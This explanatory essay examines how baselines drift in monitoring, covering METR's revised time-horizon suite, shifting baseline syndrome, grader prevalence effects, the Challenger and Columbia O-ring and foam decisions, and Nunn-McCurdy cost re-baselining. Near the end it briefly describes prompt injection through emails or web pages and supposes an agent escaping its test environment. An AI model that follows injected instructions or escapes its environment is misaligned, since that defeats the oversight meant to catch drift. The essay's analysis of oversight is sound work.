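METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, changed its main test in January 2026 and published the old and new results side by side. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR runs each model several times on every task and fits the curve

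$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The result depends on the tasks, the software that runs them and the way METR fits the curve. All three changed within about two months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53 existing ones. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It retested 14 of the 33 models that had results on the old suite. The table gives the time horizons of seven of them, in minutes.

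| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, a small change given that the old suite's confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. The comparisons between models changed much more. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of GPT-4 1106 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have required them only under the new suite.

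The estimated speed of progress also increased, with the time horizon doubling every 165 days since 2023 on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR used mostly the same models for both estimates, so part of the increase came from the new tests. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post by a reader, treated the faster estimate as the most important news in the update.

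METR checked the effect of the software by running five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect, so its increase to 320 came from the new tasks or from chance. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks. On the new suite, three models, including those two, had nearly the same time horizons with both systems. METR could make these comparisons only because the models were still available.

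In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting without changing the tasks. The old calculation included a penalty that made the curves too flat, which raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The January figures, including the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

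The results in the same analysis are still sensitive to the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. An acceptance rule based on the time horizon could therefore penalise a real improvement.

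The seven models in the table keep the same order on the new suite, and METR can compare new models with any of the 14 old ones it retested, since all of them have results on the same suite. But the ratios between models changed, and a fixed limit no longer means the same thing. The other 19 results can't be converted with a single factor, because the changes in the table range from −57% to +55%. One of those 19 is for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a value of 173 minutes on the old suite and none on the new one.

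Some of the missing models are no longer publicly available. For the full trend since 2019, METR combined old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new results for later models, and the doubling time stayed at 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends share those three early points. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the two versions separately. METR will probably need a third version soon, since its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

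## Experiments and surveys on how people's sense of normal shifts

People who read drift reports compare the system with both the baseline stored in the monitoring software and their own idea of how the system usually behaves. A written limit doesn't change with the reader's memory, but people decide which alarms to investigate, which updates to accept and when to replace the stored baseline. If 4% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, an analyst who joined when the figure was 1% will probably worry more than one who joined last month.

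### Shifting baseline syndrome

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers in his field took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. Stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation began work, and the smaller stocks became the new baseline. Pauly called this *shifting baseline syndrome*. A monitoring team would produce the same effect if it reset its baseline at every change of staff.

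The syndrome has two forms. In *generational amnesia*, younger people don't know what conditions were like before their time. In *personal amnesia*, people forget changes they lived through. Briefing new staff might prevent generational amnesia, but staff with personal amnesia would also need to see the old records, however long they had worked there.

Some striking examples come from fishing communities. In Mexico's Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised large fish had ever been common. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes a similar gap at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. Among older fishers who hauled nets from the beach, 73% recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed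 it was naturally rare. Fish that earlier fishers had ignored or used as bait had become the main catch, so a record of total catch alone could have hidden much of the change.

A difference between age groups isn't enough to show that a baseline has shifted. A fisher with 40 years at sea has had more chances of an exceptional day than one with five, so the more experienced fisher's best catch would probably be somewhat larger even if fish stocks had never changed. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was. To rule out these explanations, researchers need an independent record of past conditions.

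*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, which used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species, provides better evidence. As Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports, the baseline seemed to shift with each generation. A few participants also showed personal amnesia, since they knew roughly how common the birds were now but remembered no change. For two of the three threatened species in the study, house sparrows and tree pipits, older participants had a more accurate idea of the decline and were more willing to support conservation.

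In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) found that managers' experience had no significant effect on their estimates of how common birds were, how common they had been at most or how common they ought to be. A larger sample might have detected an effect, but the researchers calculated that any such effect would be too small to matter much in practice. People who manage wildlife often have counts and written targets to consult, which might explain why the result differs from those in the fishing villages. If so, a monitoring team with good records could also be less vulnerable to shifting baselines than the public.

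### How many years make weather normal

Surveys can show that people's baselines differ, but seldom how fast they move. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated the speed from 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They assumed that people comment more on weather they find unusual. For each county and week, they related the number of posts about weather to the current temperature and to the temperatures of the previous 15 years, measured against the average for 1981–1990. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users.

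In the cold part of the sample, a week 3°C below the old average drew extra comment at first, but not after more than five years of such temperatures. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues concluded that people judge the weather against their experience of two to eight years ago, and that the most recent two to four of those years matter most.

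Such a baseline works like a sliding reference window. Suppose the climate warms by 0.05°C a year and people's baseline is centred four years in the past. Each year will seem about 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 80 years have added 4°C. Moore and colleagues ran a more careful version of this calculation using 40 climate simulations of a future with high emissions. Although the simulated country kept warming throughout the century, 26% of years on average were cooler than people would have expected from recent experience.

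To check whether people had stopped commenting because they no longer suffered from the temperatures, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, so people had apparently stopped remarking on a problem that still affected them. A company that uses customer complaints to monitor a chatbot could similarly overlook bad answers if customers get used to them and stop reporting them.

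The number of posts is an indirect measure of what people consider normal, since people may stop talking about something they would still call unusual if asked. Some extremes also remain noticeable. In *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, an analysis of 1,605 survey responses, people who had experienced more record-breaking days rated the heat of 2022 as worse compared with earlier years. The effect was small, about 0.08 points on a five-point scale for ten such days, and these days had no significant effect on belief in climate change. A record is a comparison with every earlier measurement, so a drift report that calls an error rate the highest since launch might hold attention better than one that gives only the change since last month.

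### When the share of bad cases changes

People's judgement of single cases can shift within an hour. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students hundreds of examples, one at a time, and asked whether each belonged to a category. After a while, the researchers changed how often members of the category appeared for some students and kept it constant for the rest.

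| Study | Task | How common the category became | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this dot blue or not? | 50% → 6% | 21 | wider category |
| 2 | Same, after a warning that blue would become rare | 50% → 6% | 39 | wider |
| 3 | Same, with instructions or a bonus for consistency | 50% → 6% | 91 | wider |
| 4 | Same, with a gradual or a sudden change | 50% → 6% | 37 | wider |
| 5 | Is this dot blue or not? | 6% → 50% | 22 | narrower |
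| 6 | Is this face a threat? | 50% → 6% | 48 | wider |
| 7 | Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 33% → 4% unethical | 84 | wider |

When blue dots became rare, students began to call some purplish dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". When unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the third study, telling some students to judge each colour as they had before didn't reduce the effect. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students reduced it by about 30% on the statistical model's scale.

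The same shift could make human graders too harsh on an improving AI system. As clear failures become rarer, graders may start to reject borderline answers that they used to accept, so the recorded failure rate would fall more slowly than the actual rate. That could waste effort, but it wouldn't hide a decline in the system's performance.

Baseline creep involves the opposite case, in which failures become more common. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are clearly bad in January and another 10% are borderline. A grader who rejects all the bad answers and half of the borderline ones records a failure rate of 10%. By December, 10% are clearly bad and 15% are borderline, but the grader now rejects only one borderline answer in five. The recorded rate is 13%, but January's standard would have given 17.5%, so the record shows less than half of the increase.

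Only the fifth study tested this direction, with 22 students and coloured dots. Levari and colleagues didn't repeat it with faces or research proposals, so the evidence is weakest for the direction that matters most to baseline creep.

### The effect of feedback

Older research had found that people become *less* likely to report something when it is rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) cites a simulated baggage check in which people missed many more guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags instead of 50%. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the older findings differed from Levari's because of feedback, which Levari's students had not received.

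This preregistered study analysed the answers of 51 people recruited online. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback on every answer and 600 without. In both cases, blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total after the first 200 dots. People then called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the original study, but fewer with feedback. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

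Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "yes" and try to keep that rate steady, while people with feedback notice their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most of those mistakes are false alarms, so people with feedback become more cautious about saying "yes".

This experiment supports the original finding, though one of the original researchers helped run it. A large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, supports that finding only weakly. With feedback, volunteers became more cautious when disease was rare. Without feedback, the results leaned slightly towards a wider category, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Expertise didn't detectably change these effects, although the study measured it only crudely.

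Giving graders feedback therefore won't simply make them consistent, and may make them miss more failures when failures are rare. As failures become more common, feedback would probably make graders more willing to reject answers, which would work against creep. But regular feedback is often impossible. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. A team could still give feedback on a stored set of answers that experts have labelled.

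The mixture of cases in that set matters. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who began without feedback showed the widening effect once rounded shapes became rare. Those who began with feedback became cautious and stayed that way after it stopped. The skin-lesion study also found that practicing with feedback when disease was rare made volunteers more cautious in the next round. So if a company trains its graders on examples that are nearly all good, they may overlook failures in later work even if the grading guide stays the same.

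### Near misses

Experience can also mislead people when nothing goes wrong. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They argue that organisations struggle to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. To explain this, they distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they could calculate. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data on failures but told only one group about a near miss, to isolate its effect.

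Feeling safer after a good outcome can be rational. Suppose an engineer thinks that a system's chance of failing each month is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, an average of 17.5%. After one month without a failure, the estimate should fall to about 16%, and after ten such months to about 6%.

This reasoning fails if the engineer already knows the risk from extensive testing, because one lucky month then adds almost no information. It also fails if the risk changes, because the calculation assumes a constant risk. Under baseline creep, each update may raise the risk, so ten safe months with earlier versions are little evidence about the version now in use.

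*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when near misses make people complacent and when they prompt action, using hazards such as hurricanes and a storm that threatens an oil rig. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did *not* happen underestimate later danger and take more risks. The wording of an incident report could therefore affect how readers judge risk. "The filter missed the request, but the user didn't follow the instructions" describes a failure of the filter, while "no harm occurred" may lead a reader to treat the same event as a success.

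These experiments support one possible explanation for the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept departures from its own rules. They are weaker evidence about small losses of accuracy, because a classifier's fall from 92% to 91.6% is not a near miss, and its developers may consider the loss too small to matter.

### Gradual erosion

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seems at first sight to be the closest match to baseline creep. In four laboratory studies, participants acted as watchdogs who had to catch cheating. They were less likely to criticise people whose behaviour got worse gradually than people whose behaviour got worse in one abrupt step. A reviewer who approved ten small declines but would have rejected the same total decline in one update would be making the same error.

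However, there are serious doubts about relying on this result. Gino and Bazerman also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty pledges that has since been retracted. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* describes substantial evidence of fraud in two studies behind that paper, one attributed to Gino and the other to Dan Ariely. Both deny wrongdoing. The evidence about the 2012 paper doesn't show that the 2009 data are false. Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, has an entry for the 2009 paper that includes the question of whether she helped collect the data. Without an independent replication, the four studies justify testing the idea on reviewers but are not a good basis for a monitoring policy.

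The dot experiments don't settle whether gradual change affects people's judgment more than sudden change. In the fourth study by Levari and colleagues, the effect was about equally large whether blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly. But the study had only 37 students across three conditions, too few to rule out a modest difference, and it measured how students classified colours, not whether they would report a colleague.

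### From students and fishers to reviewers of AI updates

None of these studies asked people to oversee an AI system that slowly changed, so how far the results apply depends on the reviewer's task. Human graders who label hundreds of chatbot answers, one after another and without feedback, have a task much like the one Levari and colleagues set. Their standards will probably shift when the share of bad answers changes, though the effect could be much larger or smaller for trained staff with a written guide.

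A manager who approves updates from a monthly report usually sees totals, and weeks pass between decisions. The experiments on dots lasted for one session, so they apply to such a manager only by analogy. The weather study is closer in timescale, but most people who comment on a cold week haven't just looked at a chart of the past 30 years, whereas a manager's report could show the original error rate beside the current one.

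Generational amnesia seems a more direct risk when a monitoring team has high turnover. If the original assessors leave after two years, their successors may not know that the baseline was ever different. This is an inference from surveys about fish and birds, and the null result from environmental managers is a reason not to assume that the effect is large.

A team can measure part of the problem with anchor items, which are answers that graders labelled earlier, say a year ago, mixed in with today's answers without being marked as old. Anchor items can reveal a change in human graders as well as in an AI judge. If graders rejected 50 of 100 borderline answers last year and reject only 20 of the same answers now, their standard has changed. To tell whether individual graders changed or the staff did, the team would compare graders who took part both times with those who joined later.

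## Case studies of normalization of deviance in organisations

Organisations can also lower a standard openly, with engineers analysing each departure from it and managers signing off. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. NASA kept such detailed records that we can see which documents lowered the standard.

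### How O-ring erosion became acceptable

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built from stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, with the second ring meant as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original baseline was no erosion.

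On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring. NASA didn't enter the damage in its problem-tracking system or discuss it at the top-level review before the next flight. Formal acceptance came in 1984, after another flight had returned with erosion in two joints. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a five-step sequence that NASA repeated from launch to launch. In 1984 it went like this:

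1. Inspectors found a sign of danger, the two eroded rings.
2. Thiokol filed a problem report, which officially acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test.
4. NASA accepted the risk. The problem report noted that erosion was no constraint on future launches, and the top-level review approved the next flight on that basis.
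5. The shuttle flew in April and came back safely, with another eroded ring.

According to Vaughan, the first acceptance set a numerical standard, and a successful flight then made that standard a precedent. Engineers compared new damage with 0.090 inches instead of zero. The Commission's account shows where this and other reference points moved.

| Date | Document | What NASA accepted | Reason given |
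|---|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | Revised list of critical parts | A joint that depends on one ring | A similar joint had worked on the Titan rocket |
| March 1983 | Waiver | An exception to the rule that a system must survive one failure | Managers expected the second ring to work in most cases |
| March 1984 | Problem report and flight review | Up to 0.090 inches of erosion | The laboratory test at 0.095 inches |
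| February 1985 | Flight review | Hot gas getting past the first ring | Limited exposure, a backup ring and the 1984 review |
| July 1985 | Flight review | More flights after a ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | A stronger leak test before launch |

The February 1985 entry is the clearest example of an earlier acceptance serving as the baseline for a later one. On the January flight, hot gas had passed the first ring in four joints, and in one of them it had heated the second, backup ring for the first time. Thiokol presented 18 pages of analysis at a middle level of review but only one page at the top level. That page justified the risk partly by referring to the 1984 review. It also relied on the backup ring, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that ring more than two years earlier.

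Damage became more frequent and NASA accepted new kinds of it, but its depth didn't increase steadily. In the joints between segments, no O-ring that NASA recovered was more deeply eroded than the one from 1981, so a plot of only the deepest erosion in those joints would have shown no upward trend.

The 0.171-inch loss occurred in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle. It was almost twice the 0.090 inches that had been thought to be the maximum, a figure Thiokol had since lowered to 0.070. NASA responded with a *launch constraint*, a formal requirement to resolve the problem before flying. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for each of the next six flights. He told the Commission that the constraint required his team to check whether recent damage was "within our experience base". Each damaged ring that came back expanded that base, much as a growing reference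 window absorbs the drift it should detect.

The choice of comparison also affected how safe the joints looked. Mulloy testified that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, about two and a half times the worst loss seen between segments. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, pointed out that the flight reviews had compared a predicted loss of 0.090 inches with a tested loss of 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%.

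Five days before Challenger's launch, the tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the listing was a clerical error, but because of it the launch constraint didn't come up in the final review.

### Following the rules into danger

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, blamed a flawed decision process and concluded that NASA had accepted growing risks because it had got away with them before. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decision-making to Russian roulette.

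Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct too. She examined the three most controversial violations the Commission alleged and concluded that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed exception that followed an extra engineering review, not a decision to ignore a constraint. The phrase "acceptable risk" also appeared in charts for other shuttle parts, because NASA required engineers to judge whether the risks remaining after their safety work were acceptable.

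Vaughan probably goes too far if she means that NASA followed every rule. The Commission found that managers should have reported the launch constraint to a higher level and hadn't. It also found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the flight-review briefings. Still, much of the record supports her main point. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had themselves judged the boosters acceptable in earlier analyses, so stricter enforcement of the same procedures might have changed little.

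Vaughan gives several reasons why so many people agreed. Managers and engineers had similar training and were used to balancing safety against cost and schedule. The signs of danger were hard to interpret as they arrived. Some flights came back undamaged after a repair, some damage seemed to have an unusual cause, and frequent damage came to look routine. Senior reviewers depended on the project team's analysis, which became shorter and less ambiguous at each level. Vaughan calls this last problem *structural secrecy*, because the organisation's structure kept reviewers from seeing how serious the damage was, even though nobody was concealing it.

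### Foam strikes on Columbia

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam may have come off on every mission. Foam from the tank's left bipod ramp had come off on 10% of the flights with visible evidence.

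A few days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam similar to the one that had struck the shuttle and said it was unlikely to have been the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said, according to Vaughan's *System Effects*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that people throughout NASA had tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification. In the Challenger case, by contrast, the original limit on O-ring erosion was supported by a calculation and a laboratory test.

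*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter in which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares the accident with Challenger. The comparison therefore doesn't independently confirm her theory of normalization of deviance, which she developed from the Challenger case. The history of foam losses is still evidence that NASA kept flying with a known problem.

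Between the accidents, NASA tried to undo earlier acceptances. It carried out what Vaughan calls a re-baselining of its failure analysis, reviewing every problem on its list of critical parts, fixing those it could and shortening the list. It also began recording all anomalies to follow trends. Vaughan reports that NASA never fully carried out the recommended changes to its safety organisation, and that some of the improvements it did make were later reversed. One thorough review evidently didn't stop later decisions from moving the baseline again.

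### Everyday pressure and practical drift

Work can also become less safe without anyone approving a specific departure. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes an organisation as working within limits of solvency, staff workload and safety. Managers look for savings and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both tend to push the work towards the safety limit. Staff notice high costs and heavy workloads every day, but may not notice the safety limit until they cross it. Rasmussen therefore argues, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, that organisations in competitive markets need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

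*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulates this idea and reproduces the drift Rasmussen described. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it can't show how often real organisations behave this way.

On 14 April 1994, two US fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board (New World Encyclopedia, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*). Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the accident partly to *practical drift*, the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, usually without harm. This becomes dangerous when units have to rely on one another and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

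Suppose a company requires two people to review every update to its chatbot. In Vaughan's account, a committee studies several updates that had only one reviewer, finds no harm and records that one is enough. In Rasmussen's model, deadlines tighten until the second reviewer barely reads the update. In practical drift, the team stops using a second reviewer but never changes the written rule. In shifting baseline syndrome, new staff believe that one reviewer has always been normal.

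These differences affect how an auditor could detect the change. The committee's decision would be in the minutes, and the auditor could find practical drift by comparing the written rule with the review log. Neither check would catch the hurried reviewer, because the reviewer's name would still be on every form. The auditor would have to test the reviews, perhaps by inserting a known fault and seeing whether anyone finds it.

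### Hindsight

Knowing that O-rings destroyed Challenger makes every earlier report of a damaged ring look like a clear warning. The Commission considered the accident predictable, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, but before the launch the O-rings were among more than 700 shuttle parts in the same risk category. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises Rasmussen's related argument that people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator who compares their behaviour with the written rules can find an "error" after any accident.

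Some of the warnings before the accident were specific, however. In July 1985, six months before a joint between segments failed, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers about the ring that had never sealed. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would cost lives.

Boisjoly's memo used the word "catastrophe", but Vaughan argues that this was a routine NASA category for the consequences of a part's failure. However, Boisjoly also described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as routine terminology. Vaughan's evidence that he had accepted the boosters as flyable suggests that an engineer can be seriously worried and still approve the next step, in which case a record of approvals alone would not show the worry.

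### Accepted risks that did no harm

Researchers study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster. To estimate how dangerous normalization is, they would also need to know how often organisations accept a deviation and nothing goes wrong. The Commission's flight records allow a small count of such cases. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last. Twelve of those 23 flights had erosion in at least one joint, and all twelve returned safely.

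Twelve safe returns in a row from flights with erosion are weak evidence of safety. Even if erosion destroyed the shuttle on 22% of the flights where it occurred, there would be about a 5% chance of that happening. Counting these flights together also assumes that all erosion was equally dangerous, although some was slight and some was in the nozzle joints.

It also covers only one type of part. Vaughan notes that every mission had anomalies on many parts, and that NASA always stopped flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. A fair estimate would include every anomaly NASA accepted on those other parts. The Commission examined only the boosters' risk charts, so it couldn't tell whether the O-ring decisions were unusual.

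### Telling normalization from learning

Organisations sometimes need to relax limits in light of experience. If tests show that a part can tolerate some wear, engineers have good reason to accept it, and NASA's engineers believed they were doing this. The sequence of decisions looks the same from outside whether the new limit is right or wrong, so Vaughan's five steps aren't enough to identify normalization.

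The analysis behind a new limit can be checked against later results. Thiokol's held up until April 1985, when a nozzle O-ring eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy explained that this maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and that the leak test had failed to detect a ring that couldn't seal. That was a plausible reason to improve the test. But as Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him, the failure should also have cast doubt on the similar analysis for the other joints.

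The repair also had a known side effect. The leak test could blow holes in the protective putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. As NASA raised the test pressure in two stages, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers had a reason to accept this, because a higher-pressure test was better at finding rings that couldn't seal. But the rising rate of damage was also a reason to reconsider whether the meaning of "acceptable" had changed since 1984.

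Another check is whether the comparison uses all the relevant data. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that the cold made the O-rings unsafe. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. The managers looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. When the Commission included those flights, it found damage to the rings between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

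One of the 20 warmer flights should probably not count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. Without it, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250 if temperature made no difference. The Commission chose its temperature cutoff after the accident, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. But the data were available beforehand, and at 31°F Challenger's joints were far colder than on any earlier flight.

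### Applying the idea to AI

Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on his security blog Embrace The Red in 2025. He uses it to describe a gradual over-reliance on the outputs of language models, especially in agents that can act on their own. He considers these models unreliable components that a system's designers shouldn't trust, and he worries that companies may keep relaxing their precautions as long as nothing goes badly wrong.

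The programmer Simon Willison endorsed the comparison in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025) and connected it to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. He worries that companies won't take the problem seriously until an attack causes large, well-publicised losses.

Both writers argue by analogy, and neither the analogy nor a serious incident at an AI company is enough to show that the company normalized deviance. For example, an agent might escape its test environment because of a fault that nobody had seen before. To show normalization of deviance, investigators would need evidence that staff knew of earlier departures from a safety requirement, accepted them and then judged later ones by that more lenient standard. Dated risk assessments and approvals could provide this evidence, as they did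 for the O-rings, if the company had kept them.

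## Public records of re-baselining outside AI

In some fields outside spaceflight, public bodies routinely record baseline changes, so outsiders can count them and sometimes see what effect a new rule had.

### How weapons programmes hid rising costs

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the US Department of Defense (DOD) to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises too far above a baseline. Originally, a 15% rise required a report and a 25% rise required a formal justification.

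According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in 2016, the baseline was at first usually the previous year's report, so it moved from the start. A programme whose cost rose by 14% every year would never have reached the 15% limit, although its cost would have nearly doubled in five years. In 1994 Congress replaced the yearly report with a cost estimate that DOD prepares before each major stage of a programme. This was an improvement, but each reset still erased earlier growth from the comparison. The U.S. Code requires a baseline before development, another before production and a third before full-rate production. If the cost rose by just under 15% in each of these three stages, it would end up about 52% above the first estimate without reaching the limit.

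The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed all major defence programmes between 1996 and 2003. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) concluded that comparing costs with the latest baseline gives only one view of a programme, because each reset shortens the period covered. GAO recommended that the Department of Defense (DOD) report the full history of unit costs and notify Congress of every re-baselining. DOD agreed to the recommendations. Government Executive's *GAO* (2005) reported that DOD also called GAO's assertions "overly harsh" and said members of Congress hadn't asked for such details. Later that year, GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) found that DOD had understated the Global Hawk drone's cost increase in its report to Congress.

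### The two-baseline rule

The defence authorisation act for 2006 added a second test, which compares costs with the original baseline. A programme is in breach if it reaches any of these limits:

| | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

The U.S. Code still contained the same four percentages in August 2025.

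Suppose a helicopter's estimated cost starts at $100 million and rises by 13% in each stage. DOD sets a new baseline at the start of the second and third stages.

| Stage | Current baseline | New estimate | Growth over current | Growth over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $100.0m | $113.0m | 13% | 13.0% |
| Early production | $113.0m | $127.7m | 13% | 27.7% |
| Full-rate production | $127.7m | $144.3m | 13% | 44.3% |

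The helicopter has a significant breach under the new rule as soon as its cost reaches $130 million in the last stage, whereas DOD would have had nothing to report under the old rule.

The test against the current baseline still protects later savings. If the estimate had fallen to $80 million, become the new baseline and then risen to $96 million, DOD would have had to report the 20% increase, even though the helicopter was still cheaper than planned. An AI developer could set two similar limits on a system's error rate, one to protect the original standard and one to protect later improvements.

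DOD can reset the original baseline only after a critical breach, and must then tell Congress why. This stops managers from using a reset to avoid the second test, but it doesn't cap costs permanently. If the helicopter reached $150 million and DOD made that the new original baseline, the cost could rise to almost $225 million before it was again 50% over the baseline.

After a critical breach, DOD must find the cause and, under a 2009 law, end the programme unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. A certified programme normally has to be restructured and get new approval for its current stage.

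### What the second test changed

By DOD's count, 11 programmes that had not been in breach under the old rule immediately had significant breaches under the new test, because DOD was now comparing their costs with an older estimate, not because the costs had suddenly jumped. This is good evidence that the new test finds cost growth that the old one misses.

A transition clause spared some of the worst cases, though. If a programme was already more than 50% above its original baseline when the law took effect, its current baseline became the "original" one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reports that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk both qualified, so their growth since the first estimate didn't count as a breach. Congress had in effect re-baselined them, but it required DOD to keep reporting the first baseline beside the substitute, so the growth was still on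 record.

The same article describes 36 programmes as above their original baselines, while the Congressional Research Service describes 36 as in breach. The transition clause may explain the difference between that figure and the 11 new breaches.

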